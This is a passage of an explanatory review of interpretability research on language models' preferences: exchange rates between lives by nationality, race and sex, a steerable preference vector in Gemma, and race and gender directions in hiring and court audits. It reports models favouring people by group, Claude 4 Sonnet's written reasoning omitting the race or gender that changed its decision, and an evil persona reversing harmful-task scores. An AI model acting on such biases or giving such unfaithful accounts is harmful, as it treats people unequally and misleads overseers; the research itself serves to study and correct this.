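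The paper's first author replied that he had meant the question to be about states of the world relative to an assumed baseline, with neither option ruling out the other. He would not expect the same utilities if the question stated who dies, because that would describe a different pair of worlds. He also said that the team had tried adding "who would otherwise die" to check that each country's quality of health care wasn't distorting the answers. The size of the rates barely changed, he said, and he thought the added words made it clear enough that only one group would survive. On malaria, he pointed out that the experiment referred only to terminal illness, which occurs everywhere.

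These replies don't fully answer the criticism. If the questions are about states of the world relative to a baseline, the results support a claim about which news the model ranks higher, which isn't what "trading ten American lives for one Japanese life" suggests. If the questions are about whom to save, stating the consequences shouldn't have removed most of the gap. The critic also argued, based on the released code, that the published country results came from questions without "who would otherwise die", and the discussion ended without settling this.

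Mazeika and colleagues tested many superficial changes on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, changed the option labels, rephrased the question and inserted it into long programming tasks. Utilities remained highly correlated across these changes. But none of the changes made clear what would happen to the people in the rejected option. A high correlation across varied outcomes is also weak evidence that the ratio between two very similar ones stayed the same. For example, the asteroid can stay at the bottom of the list while the exchange rate between lives in Japan and the United States falls from 6 to 2.

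Another critic asked what "willing to trade" should mean. It could mean that GPT-4o gives military advice that sacrifices ten Americans to save one Japanese person, or weights charities' results by nationality, or accepts higher risks for American workers when it runs a company. Researchers could test each of these in simulations, and the forced choices provide little evidence about any of them. The paper's closest test is a set of open-ended questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the utilities predict some answers outside the A-or-B format, though the questions are still hypothetical. The first author thought that hypothetical answers matter anyway, since most people would worry about someone who claimed to hate a whole country's people, even if that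 person hadn't attacked anyone.

He also conceded, perhaps most importantly, that letting the model reason before it answered brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. He compared the two sets of answers to fast and slow thinking in people, but gave no figures. Some readers concluded that the effect disappears in reasoning models, which is more than he claimed. If reasoning does bring the rates closer to 1, a probe fitted to the quick answers might fail to predict what the same model chooses after reasoning. Researchers should therefore record activations both before and after the reasoning, and fit separate utilities to the two sets of choices.

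### Newer models, race and sex

In October 2025 a blogger repeated the experiment on then-current models, using a similar method. The questions were again about terminal illness, but the groups now included races, sexes and categories of immigrants.

Most of the models valued white lives much less than those of other races. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a white life was worth one eighth of a black life and one eighteenth of a South Asian life. GPT-5 valued the other races almost equally, but white lives only about one twentieth as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 were similar to GPT-5. The differences between the sexes were generally smaller and favoured women. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a man at about two thirds of a woman, and GPT-5 Mini valued one woman the same as 4.35 men. Only Grok 4 Fast was roughly equal across both race and sex. The blogger suspected that its developer,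 xAI, had intended this, but had no direct evidence.

This makes it unlikely that the original finding was peculiar to GPT-4o. It is weaker evidence that the finding is about priorities, because the objections to short forced-choice questions apply here too.

The results on immigration are the most useful for separating associations from priorities. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" first and "illegal aliens" second from last, above only agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The two terms refer to largely the same people, so if the model had a fixed priority for them, it should have ranked them about the same under either name. It seems more likely that the utilities partly reflect the tone of the words, since "illegal alien" is common in hostile writing and "undocumented immigrant" in sympathetic writing. The model may also treat the choice of term as a sign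 of the asker's views and adapt its answer to them.

The 2025 critic had similarly found that GPT-4o mini valued extra years of healthy life for "you" far more than for "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". Mazeika and colleagues had interpreted GPT-4o's high value for "you" as selfishness, but the model may not have connected the word with itself. Both examples suggest testing any proposed priority direction by describing the same people in different words and checking whether the reading stays the same.

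### Rankings by influence and trust

In 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* extended the method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The dashboard ranks prominent people, companies and countries. Its country rankings are based on two questions: which country's growing influence the model would welcome more, and which country it trusts more to be a force for good.

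Neither question is about saving lives. A model could distrust a country's government and still treat its citizens like anyone else when allocating hospital beds. A sensible answer about trust also depends on factual knowledge of how a country has behaved. The board for people comes closer to priorities, because one of its four questions is whom the model cares about more, but it covers prominent individuals rather than social groups.

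The dashboard's scores come from a *Bradley–Terry* model, which resembles the Thurstonian one but has a single number s for each option:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_x − s_y))

The Center for AI Safety converts these numbers to the Elo scale used in chess. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so the model would pick one country over the other in about ten of every eleven comparisons. This is not an exchange rate of 10, because the questions involve no quantities and so don't show how many lives in one country the model would trade for a life in the other.

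Each pair appears once in each order, and the fit leaves out refusals. The models run with their thinking mode disabled but must write a brief reason before choosing. The rankings therefore can't show how the preferences change after longer reasoning, the condition in which the 2025 paper's first author had reported the largest change. Readers can use the published reasons to check how often a model justifies its choice with facts about a country, though the stated reason may not be the real cause.

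### Predicting and deciding about the same people

It is unclear whether the model is deciding something or reacting to a description when it answers the exchange-rate questions. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates two tasks in a benchmark of 697 scenarios from criminal justice, housing, education, customer service, content moderation and hiring. Each scenario describes two people with identical qualifications or circumstances who differ in race, gender, class or age, often in several of these at once. A *descriptive* version asks what is likely to happen to them, and a *normative* version asks what should happen.

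Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified each answer as equal treatment or as favouring one of the two people. A human annotator who couldn't see its labels agreed with 98.8% of them in a sample of 720. The main score is the rate of equal-treatment answers in the normative version minus the rate in the descriptive version. A model scores high if it predicts unequal treatment but chooses equal treatment.

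In the criminal justice scenarios where the two people differed only in race, Claude Opus 4.6 gave unequal verdicts 93% of the time when asked what was likely and 0% of the time when asked what should happen. Across all the criminal justice scenarios, about 78% of its unequal predictions favoured the white defendant, consistent with documented disparities in sentencing. The model evidently used information about how race affects sentencing in its predictions but not in its own decisions.

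All six models in the study had a normative rate of 0.00 on these race-only scenarios, but their descriptive rates ranged from 0.00 for GPT-5.5 to 1.00 for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. A test that measured only decisions would miss this difference. GPT-OSS 120B would look highly discriminatory from its predictions alone, even though it treated both defendants equally in every decision.

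Bhargava and colleagues measured only the models' answers, so their results can't show whether prediction and decision use different directions. But their paired questions would suit a change-of-context test. A priority direction should separate the two defendants only when the model's own decision favours one of them, and in these scenarios it never does. If a supposed priority direction still separated them, it would more likely represent race or the expected sentence.

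The difference between the versions depends partly on how clearly the prompt indicates the task. In a simplified version of the prompt, deleting the word "likely" from the descriptive question reduced GPT-OSS 120B's average score from 0.51 to 0.06, because the model then gave many more equal verdicts. If one word can change which task a model performs, a question about the "implied state of the world" can be interpreted in many ways.

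The criminal justice prompts let the model give both people the same outcome. In hiring and housing, where only one person could get the job or the home, the normative prompt ended by telling the model to select one candidate. The results there were very different, with Claude Opus 4.6 making an unequal decision in 92% of the hiring scenarios where the candidates differed only in race.

Much of this was due to the order of the candidates. The main experiment always listed the more privileged person first, so Bhargava and colleagues repeated it with the order reversed. They scored the unequal decisions from +1, if all of them favoured the privileged candidate, to −1, if all favoured the marginalised one. In hiring, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.68 when the privileged candidate came first and −0.91 when they came second. The average of the two scores, about −0.11, measures the effect of who the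 candidate was, and half the difference between them, about 0.80, measures the effect of the order. Testing only the original order would have made Sonnet appear to favour privileged applicants, when it mostly favoured whoever came first.

After this correction, all six models leaned towards the marginalised candidate in hiring, with scores from −0.11 to −0.58, so the leaning is probably not just an effect of position. It broadly matches the direction of the exchange rates for race, though most of the hiring pairs also differed in gender or age. To find out how much the leaning depended on being forced to choose, Bhargava and colleagues removed the instruction to select one candidate and left everything else the same. The table gives the share of these scenarios in which each model judged the candidates equal.

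| Model | Told to select one | Instruction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Most of the unequal decisions disappeared once the models no longer had to choose. The exchange-rate questions allowed only A or B, so the utilities estimated from them may also describe how a model breaks ties between people it would otherwise treat the same. Tie-breaking still matters when a system has to pick one person, such as when two patients need the same hospital bed. But a direction fitted to such choices could reflect only tie-breaking and have no influence on decisions in which the model can treat both patients equally. To find out, researchers would have to offer "no preference" as a third answer and check whether the direction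 still predicts the model's answers.

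## A preference vector in Gemma and Qwen

The probes that Mazeika and colleagues trained could predict a model's choices, but perhaps only by detecting facts that tend to go with them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) made probably the most direct attempt so far to tell representations of such facts apart from representations of preference. They distinguish an *evaluative representation*, which tracks how favourable something is to the model in its current context, from a *descriptive* one, which tracks a property of the thing itself. A model might represent an ice cream as good, which is evaluative, or as cold, which is descriptive. By these definitions, a priority direction is evaluative, while group and association directions are descriptive.

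A descriptive representation predicts choices well only while the model's preferences stay the same, so Gilg and colleagues set three conditions for calling a direction evaluative. The direction must predict what the model chooses, the value it assigns to an option must change when the model's preference for that option changes, and steering along it must change the choice.

### Predicting choices between tasks

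The options were 6,000 tasks from five public collections, including real requests to ChatGPT, simple instructions, competition maths problems, harmful requests, and prompts that put a model's values in conflict. The models were Gemma-3-27B from Google and the larger Qwen-3.5-122B from Alibaba. Each question presented two tasks in random order, and the model had to choose one and complete it, so its choice had a consequence, unlike the hypothetical rescues in the exchange-rate questions. Gilg and colleagues then fitted a utility to every task using the same method as Mazeika and colleagues.

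Next, Gilg and colleagues gave the model one task at a time, with no choice to make, and recorded its activation at the end of the user's message. They trained a linear probe on 4,000 of the tasks to predict a task's utility from this activation. They call the probe's weights the *preference vector*. Because the probe receives only one task at a time, it can't work by comparing options or recognising the letter of the chosen one.

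On tasks left out of the training, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. Gilg and colleagues also sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. The correlations fell only to 0.834 and 0.872, so the probes had learned more than which topics the models like.

For comparison, they trained a probe on the vectors of a text encoder with 8 billion parameters. It did worse than the probes on both models, and the gap was wider on unfamiliar topics. The baseline's performance depends heavily on the encoder. Gilg's earlier report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used a very small encoder, whose correlation on unfamiliar topics was only 0.35, compared with 0.82 for Gemma. A reader objected that this comparison was unfair. With the 8-billion-parameter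 encoder, the baseline came close to the 0.63 reached by a probe on Gemma before any assistant training. So the content of a task explains much of its utility, but not all.

### When the preferences change

The second condition is harder to meet, and the tests of it are the most original part of the study. In the simplest test, the researchers added a sentence such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" to the prompt. This changed how often the model chose tasks about cheese, and the changes in the probe's scores for those tasks had a correlation of about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices. In a harder test, the prompt expressed a love of cheese and a dislike of maths, and the task was a maths problem about cheese. The prompt didn't specify which preference should take priority, but the probe's scores still followed the model's choices, with a correlation of 0.88.

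Another test used ten-sentence biographies that were identical except for one sentence. For example, the character was fascinated by talks about AI in one version and found them painfully dull in the other. Gilg and colleagues compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two versions. The task on the matching subject came first in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. A probe that responded only to shared words would have failed, because both versions mention the subject.

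The best-known result involves a *persona*, a character that the prompt tells the model to play. Gilg and colleagues call the model's default character the Assistant, and they wrote a prompt for an evil character who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless request on the same topic and wrote a reply carrying out each request. Then they placed each reply in the model's turn, as if the model had written it, and read the probe at the end. The table gives the average score for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones in Gemma.

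| Persona | Preference vector | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil | +1.15 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, harmful tasks scored higher than harmless ones along a vector fitted only to the Assistant's choices. A probe that detected harmfulness would have ranked them the same way under both personas, since the requests and replies were the same. Not every persona reversed the order. With a prompt for Aura, a character who claims to have inner experience, harmful tasks still scored lower than harmless ones, though the gap was smaller.

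The text encoder's score stayed negative on the same conversations, including the persona prompt, so the sign change probably doesn't come from surface features that any good encoder would represent. It could still come from a richer description that Gemma computes and the encoder doesn't, such as "this reply suits the character". The encoder's score also moved in the same direction as the preference vector's, by 2.2 compared with 5.7. In a similar test with true and false statements, the encoder's score did change sign when the prompt instructed the model to lie. A text encoder can therefore detect some reversals of this kind, so its failure to detect this one may partly be a weakness of the encoder.

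The sign change is also less general than the table suggests, because it appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the model's own turn. At the end of the user's message, where the probe was trained, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks narrowed under the evil persona but didn't reverse. In Qwen, the gap didn't reverse at either position.

### Steering the choice

To test the third condition, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma two tasks, added the preference vector to the activations over one task's words and subtracted it over the other's. They used 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders. The maximum steering strength was 6% of a typical activation's length. When Gemma chose a task, it chose the steered one about 1% of the time at the most negative strength, rising to about 99% at the most positive. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The vector worked about as well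 on pairs of one harmful and one harmless task, where one would expect Gemma to already have a strong preference.

The researchers presented each pair in both orders and applied the steering to either position, so a preference for the letter A or B can't explain this result, although it could explain the results of Gao and colleagues. In another experiment, they replaced the activation at the end of the user's message with the one from a version of the question that listed the tasks in the opposite order. This reversed the model's choice about 84% of the time. The choice still reversed about 75% of the time when they also renamed the tasks from A and B to 1 and 2, but only about 31% of the time when they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. By the end of the prompt, the activation seems to encode both the position the model will pick and the task it prefers, and the task accounts for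 more of the effect.

The near-total control depends partly on the researchers' choices. They picked the layer in a preliminary test and settled on the range of doses, which they describe as exploratory, after looking at the main results. In the earlier report, steering with a probe from a later layer changed choices by only about 17 percentage points, even though the test included only pairs where the model had no firm preference. When both tasks were harmless and only one was steered, the vector worked mostly by making that task less attractive. A large negative dose on one task always made the model choose the other, but a positive dose made the model only a little more likely to choose the steered task. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most ordinary tasks highly.

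Removing the vector had almost no effect. Ablating it at every token left Gemma's choice unchanged in 98–99% of pairs, even at the layer where steering worked best. Ablating a random direction changed more choices, with agreement between 75% and 96%. Further probes, trained after the first vector had been removed, still predicted utilities well on familiar topics but not on new ones. The model may therefore compute its choice from many directions. Steering strongly along one would then override the others, while removing it would leave enough information to make the same choice.

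A utility may simply be a convenient summary of a model's choices, or it may be an internal quantity on a common scale that produces those choices. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026), a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, weighs Gilg and colleagues' evidence against several similar studies. He regards their steering result as the strongest evidence so far for something close to the second possibility, but adds that because ablation changed so little, they have found at most part of the mechanism.

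### Transfer between personas

If the vector tracked only what the Assistant likes, it should predict another persona's choices only as far as that persona shares the Assistant's tastes. Gilg and colleagues tested this with six other personas in Gemma, including a mathematician, a slacker and a contrarian. For each, the Assistant's vector predicted choices better than shared tastes alone would allow. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's utilities, but +0.243 with the vector's scores, read from activations under the evil prompt. The difference is real and in the expected direction, but a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences. In the earlier report, a probe applied to a persona with the same name had a correlation of −0.16, so the result seems to depend on details of the set-up.

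Steering transferred better than prediction. Averaged over the six personas, the share of choices that went to the steered task rose from about 0.05 to 0.95.

The researchers also trained a separate probe for each persona and measured the angles between the probes. The average cosine was only 0.09 and the highest was 0.31, yet each probe predicted every other persona's utilities better than the similarity in their tastes would explain. Someone who looked only at the angles might have concluded that each persona has its own preference representation.

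Results were mixed for personas created by further training rather than by a prompt. In a small Llama model with eleven trained characters, the original model's probe beat the similarity baseline for all eleven. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, transfer nearly disappeared, with correlations of −0.10 from the Assistant to the sadist and +0.05 in the other direction. An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, in the ICML 2026 listing, described the representation as "largely shared across personas". The revised version claims only that some preference information transfers between prompted personas, which fits the evidence better.

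### Preference, compliance or prominence

Gilg and colleagues offer several arguments that the vector does not track how well a task complies with the persona prompt. They consider this possibility because the evil prompt more or less lists the tasks that the character wants to do. They trained the probe without any persona prompt. When the model played the evil persona and had to choose between a harmful and a harmless task, adding the vector to the harmless task made the model choose it, against its instructions. If the vector simply increased obedience to the prompt, the model should have chosen the harmful task no matter which task they added the vector to. Steering also worked nearly as well when they moved the persona prompt to an earlier message.

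These results are strong evidence against a general obedience setting. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the vector labels each task as roughly "the kind of thing I am supposed to do here", because adding such a label to the harmless task would also lead the model to choose it. The maths problems about cheese are better evidence against this idea, because the prompt in that test didn't settle what the model should do. Even so, for a model that is always playing some character, it may be hard to distinguish "what this character should do" from "what I prefer".

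A simpler possibility is that the vector makes a task more prominent, so that the model is more likely to write about it. A reader of the earlier report raised a version of this objection, and Gilg and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out every explanation of this type. The earlier report even contains a little evidence for it. Steering at the start of the model's turn noticeably changed how the model rated a task, but steering over the task's own words did not. Asking the model which of the two tasks it would rather avoid could test the idea. Adding the vector to a task should make the model name that task less often if the vector represents value, and more often if it represents prominence.

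The vector may also encode more than a preference between tasks. The same probes separated true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen, without being trained to do so. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, had already reported a single axis that encodes both what a model treats as good and which factual claims it agrees with. Steering along the preference vector also changed how readily Gemma refused requests.

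However, the vector probably doesn't represent only harmfulness. When Gilg and colleagues left out the main collection of harmful requests and fitted everything again, the new vector had a cosine of 0.959 with the original. Leaving out the simple everyday instructions changed the vector more, reducing the cosine to 0.705.

### What is missing in Qwen

Qwen's probe was more accurate than Gemma's, but steering Qwen with it hardly worked. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks and six layers, the largest difference between positive and negative steering was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering didn't help.

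The pilot was small, and Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Other researchers have found that steering along a single direction is less effective in such models, so Qwen may still use the information despite the failure. But only Gemma has met all three conditions. In Qwen, the vector could be a very good record of what the model will choose without the rest of the model using it much. Gilg and colleagues also raise the possibility that a smaller model has to represent many preferences in a shared space, while a larger one can represent them separately. If so, a result from Gemma could be a poor guide to the largest current models.

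Even in Gemma, the results for the three conditions don't all come from the same vector. The sign change under the evil persona comes from a probe on layer 32, and the steering results come from a separate probe on layer 23. The vectors from layer 26 onwards point in similar directions, but those from earlier layers are less aligned with them.

### Pain and pleasure in a points game

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, also looked for a link between representation and choice, but started with a description instead of a set of choices. They told Gemma 2 9B, a smaller and older model, to maximise its points by picking 1, 2 or 3, each with its own point value. Some prompts added that picking 3 would cause the model pain, and others that picking 2 would give it pleasure. Without these additions, the model always picked 3. When 3 came with pain, however mild, the model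 almost never picked 3. When 2 came with pleasure, it picked 2 about 98% of the time if the prompt gave the intensity as a number, but only 0.25% of the time if the prompt described it in words.

Linear probes separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, from the first layers onwards. The score shows little, because Bianco and Shiller tested the probes on the prompts used to fit them, and the two sets of prompts contain different words. A baseline that only counted words scored 0.741, where 0.5 is chance. Since one set contains "pain" and the other "pleasure", counting words should separate them perfectly, so the baseline probably understates what the wording alone reveals. Pain was also always attached to 3 and pleasure to 2, so the direction between the two sets may partly represent the numbers. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of how language models process good and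 bad outcomes, controlled for such problems better by keeping the topic of a prompt the same while changing the outcome. It found that the measured effect reversed more often than chance would predict.

Steering along the pain–pleasure direction had only modest effects. The model's score for "2" was normally 1.25 higher than its score for "3". A very large push towards pleasure raised this lead by 0.94, and an equal push towards pain lowered it by 1.56. Small pushes did almost nothing, and at one layer the effect reversed. A push of the same size along the direction that directly favours writing "2" over "3" changed the lead by about 50. Removing the pain–pleasure direction reduced the lead only from 1.25 to 1.125.

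So in this model, a direction that distinguishes pain from pleasure almost perfectly has little effect on the model's choice, even though that choice depends heavily on whether the prompt mentions pain or pleasure. The preference vector in the larger Gemma has a much greater effect, perhaps because Gilg and colleagues fitted it to choices rather than to descriptions. But the models, tasks and layers also differed, so the comparison can't show that this is the reason.

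### Tasks and people

All the options in the main experiment were tasks, and **the study does not show how the preference vector scores people from different social groups**. Gilg and colleagues also didn't look for group or association directions, so their results don't show how much such directions would overlap with the preference vector.

Their most relevant test for social groups was about politics. They turned survey questions into first-person statements that a Democrat or a Republican might make, and placed them in the model's turn. The prompt told the model that it was either a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. In Qwen, the side whose statements scored higher on the vector switched when the prompt changed. In Gemma, the two sides' scores differed widely under the Democrat prompt but hardly at all under the Republican one. In the test with harmful tasks, by contrast,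 only Gemma's scores changed sign.

The political test measures which opinions suit the character the model is playing, not whether the model would treat a Democrat better than a Republican. It also can't separate associations from priorities, because the prompts describe each party's values in only a sentence or two. For survey questions these sentences don't cover, the model has to use its associations with Democrats or Republicans to infer what the character would favour. A stereotype would then determine the reading on the preference vector, even if the vector itself is evaluative.

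To apply the vector to the hospital case, researchers would have to read its score while the model chooses which patient gets the bed, then use the vector to steer the model at the words that describe one patient, as Gilg and colleagues did with tasks. Scoring the two patients' notes would not be enough because a note is not a task, and a high score for a request to summarise the Swiss patient's note might only reflect a preference for summarising it.

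## Race and gender directions in hiring and medical decisions

The preference-vector experiments changed how much a model favoured a task. Other researchers change what a model represents about a person's race or gender, then check whether its decision about that person changes too. If it does, the race or gender direction influences the decision. Even then, the model may not rank one group above another in worth, since it could be estimating that a disease is more common in one of them.

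### Interview rates with realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models decide whether to interview job applicants. They took about 110 real résumés from IT workers and changed the names and pronouns so that the same résumé appeared to come from a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the main results average over the four.

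With simple prompts, the four open models' interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by at most about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location, culture text from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps then reached as much as 12 points (15 with some individual instructions) and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points when the prompt described Meta. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same description. These gaps disappeared when the models wrote a short justification before answering, but returned when the prompt also included an instruction to be highly selective.

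The cause of the gaps is still unclear. The passages praising diversity on Meta's careers page don't seem to explain the gaps, which stayed about the same size after Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages.

The models' written reasoning didn't help to reveal this bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. In one case, it recommended interviewing Tamika Williams, judging that her long IT experience in the military would transfer to Meta. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly military.

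An interview decision is closer to a priority than a risk estimate is, because the model grants or withholds an interview. However, the model evaluated each candidate separately, so it never had to choose between them. It may also have treated the same résumé as stronger evidence of ability for some candidates, for instance if it associated being Black with having overcome more obstacles to get the same experience.

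### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks then tried to close the gaps by editing activations. This requires access to a model's internals, so they edited only the open models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma-3. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Claude models only by examining their outputs.

They took the race and gender directions from a separate dataset of short, artificial descriptions of decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a loan. At each layer, they computed a difference in means between the texts about white people and those about Black people, using the activations at all tokens, and divided each entry by its standard deviation. Scaling this vector to length 1 gives the race direction u. If r₊ and r₋ are the average activations for the two groups, the midpoint between them along u is

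b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

*Affine concept editing* moves every activation v to this midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose activations average 5 along the race direction for texts about white people and 3 for texts about Black people. The edit sets every activation's value along that direction to 4. Ablation would set it to 0, which may be far from anything the model normally produces. In early tests, ablation worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The final method edits activations along the race and gender directions together, at every token and in every layer.

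The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all of them. Karvonen and Marks also tested it on anonymous résumés to which they had added membership of a college alumni network. Without the edit, the models favoured alumni of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over alumni of Georgetown and Emory. The edit, which used a race direction from unrelated texts, removed most of this preference. This is fairly good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college, and not just responding to its prestige or region.

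The edit probably doesn't remove all information about race, though. Dividing by the standard deviations generally means that u is not parallel to the original difference between the averages, so part of that difference remains and a linear probe might still find it. The gaps closed anyway, which suggests that the decisions depended mainly on the part that the edit removed.

Karvonen and Marks did not intend to remove stereotypes. They note that an edited model might still link nurses to caregiving, and caregiving to women. They measured decisions, not associations, so their results are compatible with a model that keeps its stereotypes but in which they no longer affect how it screens résumés.

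An earlier experiment was less encouraging. Fabien, a researcher at the auditing organisation SaferAI, looked for a gender direction in GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. Using pairs of sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", Fabien searched for a direction along which swapping the two activations' components also swaps the model's predictions. The direction worked on harder sentences and even in French, but Fabien reported in a note added later that ablating it did not consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks.

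The two findings could both be true. A direction can control whether the model writes "his" or "her" while the links between occupations and gender remain elsewhere, as they did in the repaired word embeddings. Karvonen and Marks also used larger models, edited every layer, and measured interview rates instead of benchmark scores.

### What else the edit changed

To check whether the edits had damaged the models, Karvonen and Marks tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and compared the overall share of candidates the models accepted. The table shows both, with acceptance rates from the realistic prompts.

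| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

MMLU scores are weak evidence about a model's priorities. The questions have correct answers and don't require the model to choose between people, so its score could stay the same even if it changed which people it favours.

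The acceptance rates are more informative. They changed by at most 1.8 points with simple prompts, but with realistic prompts Gemma-3 12B's rate rose by 13.5 points after the edit. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the realistic setting mainly to the correction of bias, but that probably doesn't fully explain this model's increase. Suppose its race and gender gaps were both 12 points, the largest gap in the results averaged over the four instructions, and that the two add up. White men's acceptance rate would then be 24 points below Black women's, with the other two groups halfway between. Raising everyone to the level of Black women would increase the average by 12 points, which is less than 13.5.

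The edit seems to have made Gemma-3 12B more likely to say yes to interviewing candidates in general. Perhaps the race or gender direction overlaps with whatever the model uses to choose between yes and no. Or the edit may simply have disturbed this model more than the others, since its MMLU score also fell the most. Editing along random directions would help to tell these explanations apart. Another useful test is whether the edited model still ranks candidates in the same order by experience and skill. If it does, the edit has lowered the threshold for an interview without changing the model's criteria.

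### Varying a direction to audit a decision

Instead of removing a group direction, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, vary it and measure how far the decision moves. They first delete any explicit mention of gender or race from the prompt. They then change the activation h at one layer to

h′ = h − ρ v̂ + λ v

where v is the group direction, v̂ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and ρ is how far h extends along it from the average for neutral texts. Subtracting ρ v̂ makes the activation neutral, and λ v then moves it towards one group or the other. Cyberey and colleagues use values of λ from −1 to 1, which are meant to cover the model's normal range. They fit a straight line to the model's answers, and the slope of that line is its *sensitivity*. A slope of 5 means that moving from neutral to one end changes the outcome by about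 5 percentage points.

They tested small models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four simulated tasks: judging a defendant from a single remark, rating a loan applicant's credit risk, admitting students to a university, and answering medical exam questions. For comparison, they ran conventional audits, which change the prompt rather than steer the model. On admissions and medical questions, most effects were below 1 point with either method, so steering doesn't reveal bias in every task.

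In the credit risk test, when the applicant's gender was stated, Llama 3.1 8B's predicted probability of bad credit was only 0.69 points lower for women than for men. Steering gave a slope of 5.11, also in women's favour. To find out which was more realistic, Cyberey and colleagues left gender unstated and added first names. They found a gap of 4.26 points between names used almost only by women and names used almost only by men, and the gap shrank as they included more ambiguous names. The model evidently depended on gender in a way that the audit with stated gender had missed. This makes the steering test more credible, although the figures aren't strictly comparable, because a slope covers only half the range between the two ends, and names also carry information about age and class.

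The results on race are harder to interpret. In the courtroom task, the conventional audit compared remarks in African American English with the same remarks in standard American English. Cyberey and colleagues also tried stating the defendant's race. They steered with two race directions, one built from similar pairs of sentences and the other from texts in which people wrote as members of different racial groups. The table shows the effect on conviction rates in percentage points. Positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants.

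| Model | Dialect in prompt | Race stated in prompt | Steering, dialect direction | Steering, identity direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Saul-7B, a model for legal texts, has a slope of almost 20 with one direction, the most striking number in the study, but less than 5 with the other. Cyberey and colleagues think this is because the two directions came from different layers and had different scales. An auditor who built only one direction would have reached a very different conclusion about how biased the model is, depending on which one they built.

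Stating that a defendant is Black led to fewer convictions in all four models, while steering towards the "Black" end of the race direction led to more. If the race directions represented only the defendant's group, we would expect both effects to have the same sign. The directions quite likely also carry stereotypes, since Cyberey and colleagues chose texts that contain both explicit signs of a group and implicit associations with it, and their gender direction comes from sentences full of stereotyped traits. Alternatively, the models may have learned to be careful when a prompt names a race, and steering may bypass this caution. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

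Cyberey and colleagues also argue geometrically that if the model's decision depends on a single direction at the steered layer, zero sensitivity means the group direction is perpendicular to that direction. They suggest that a large slope like Saul-7B's may mean that the model's representation of race overlaps with the features that determine its decision. But the slope could be just as large if a later layer used the race direction to change a separate direction that determines the decision.

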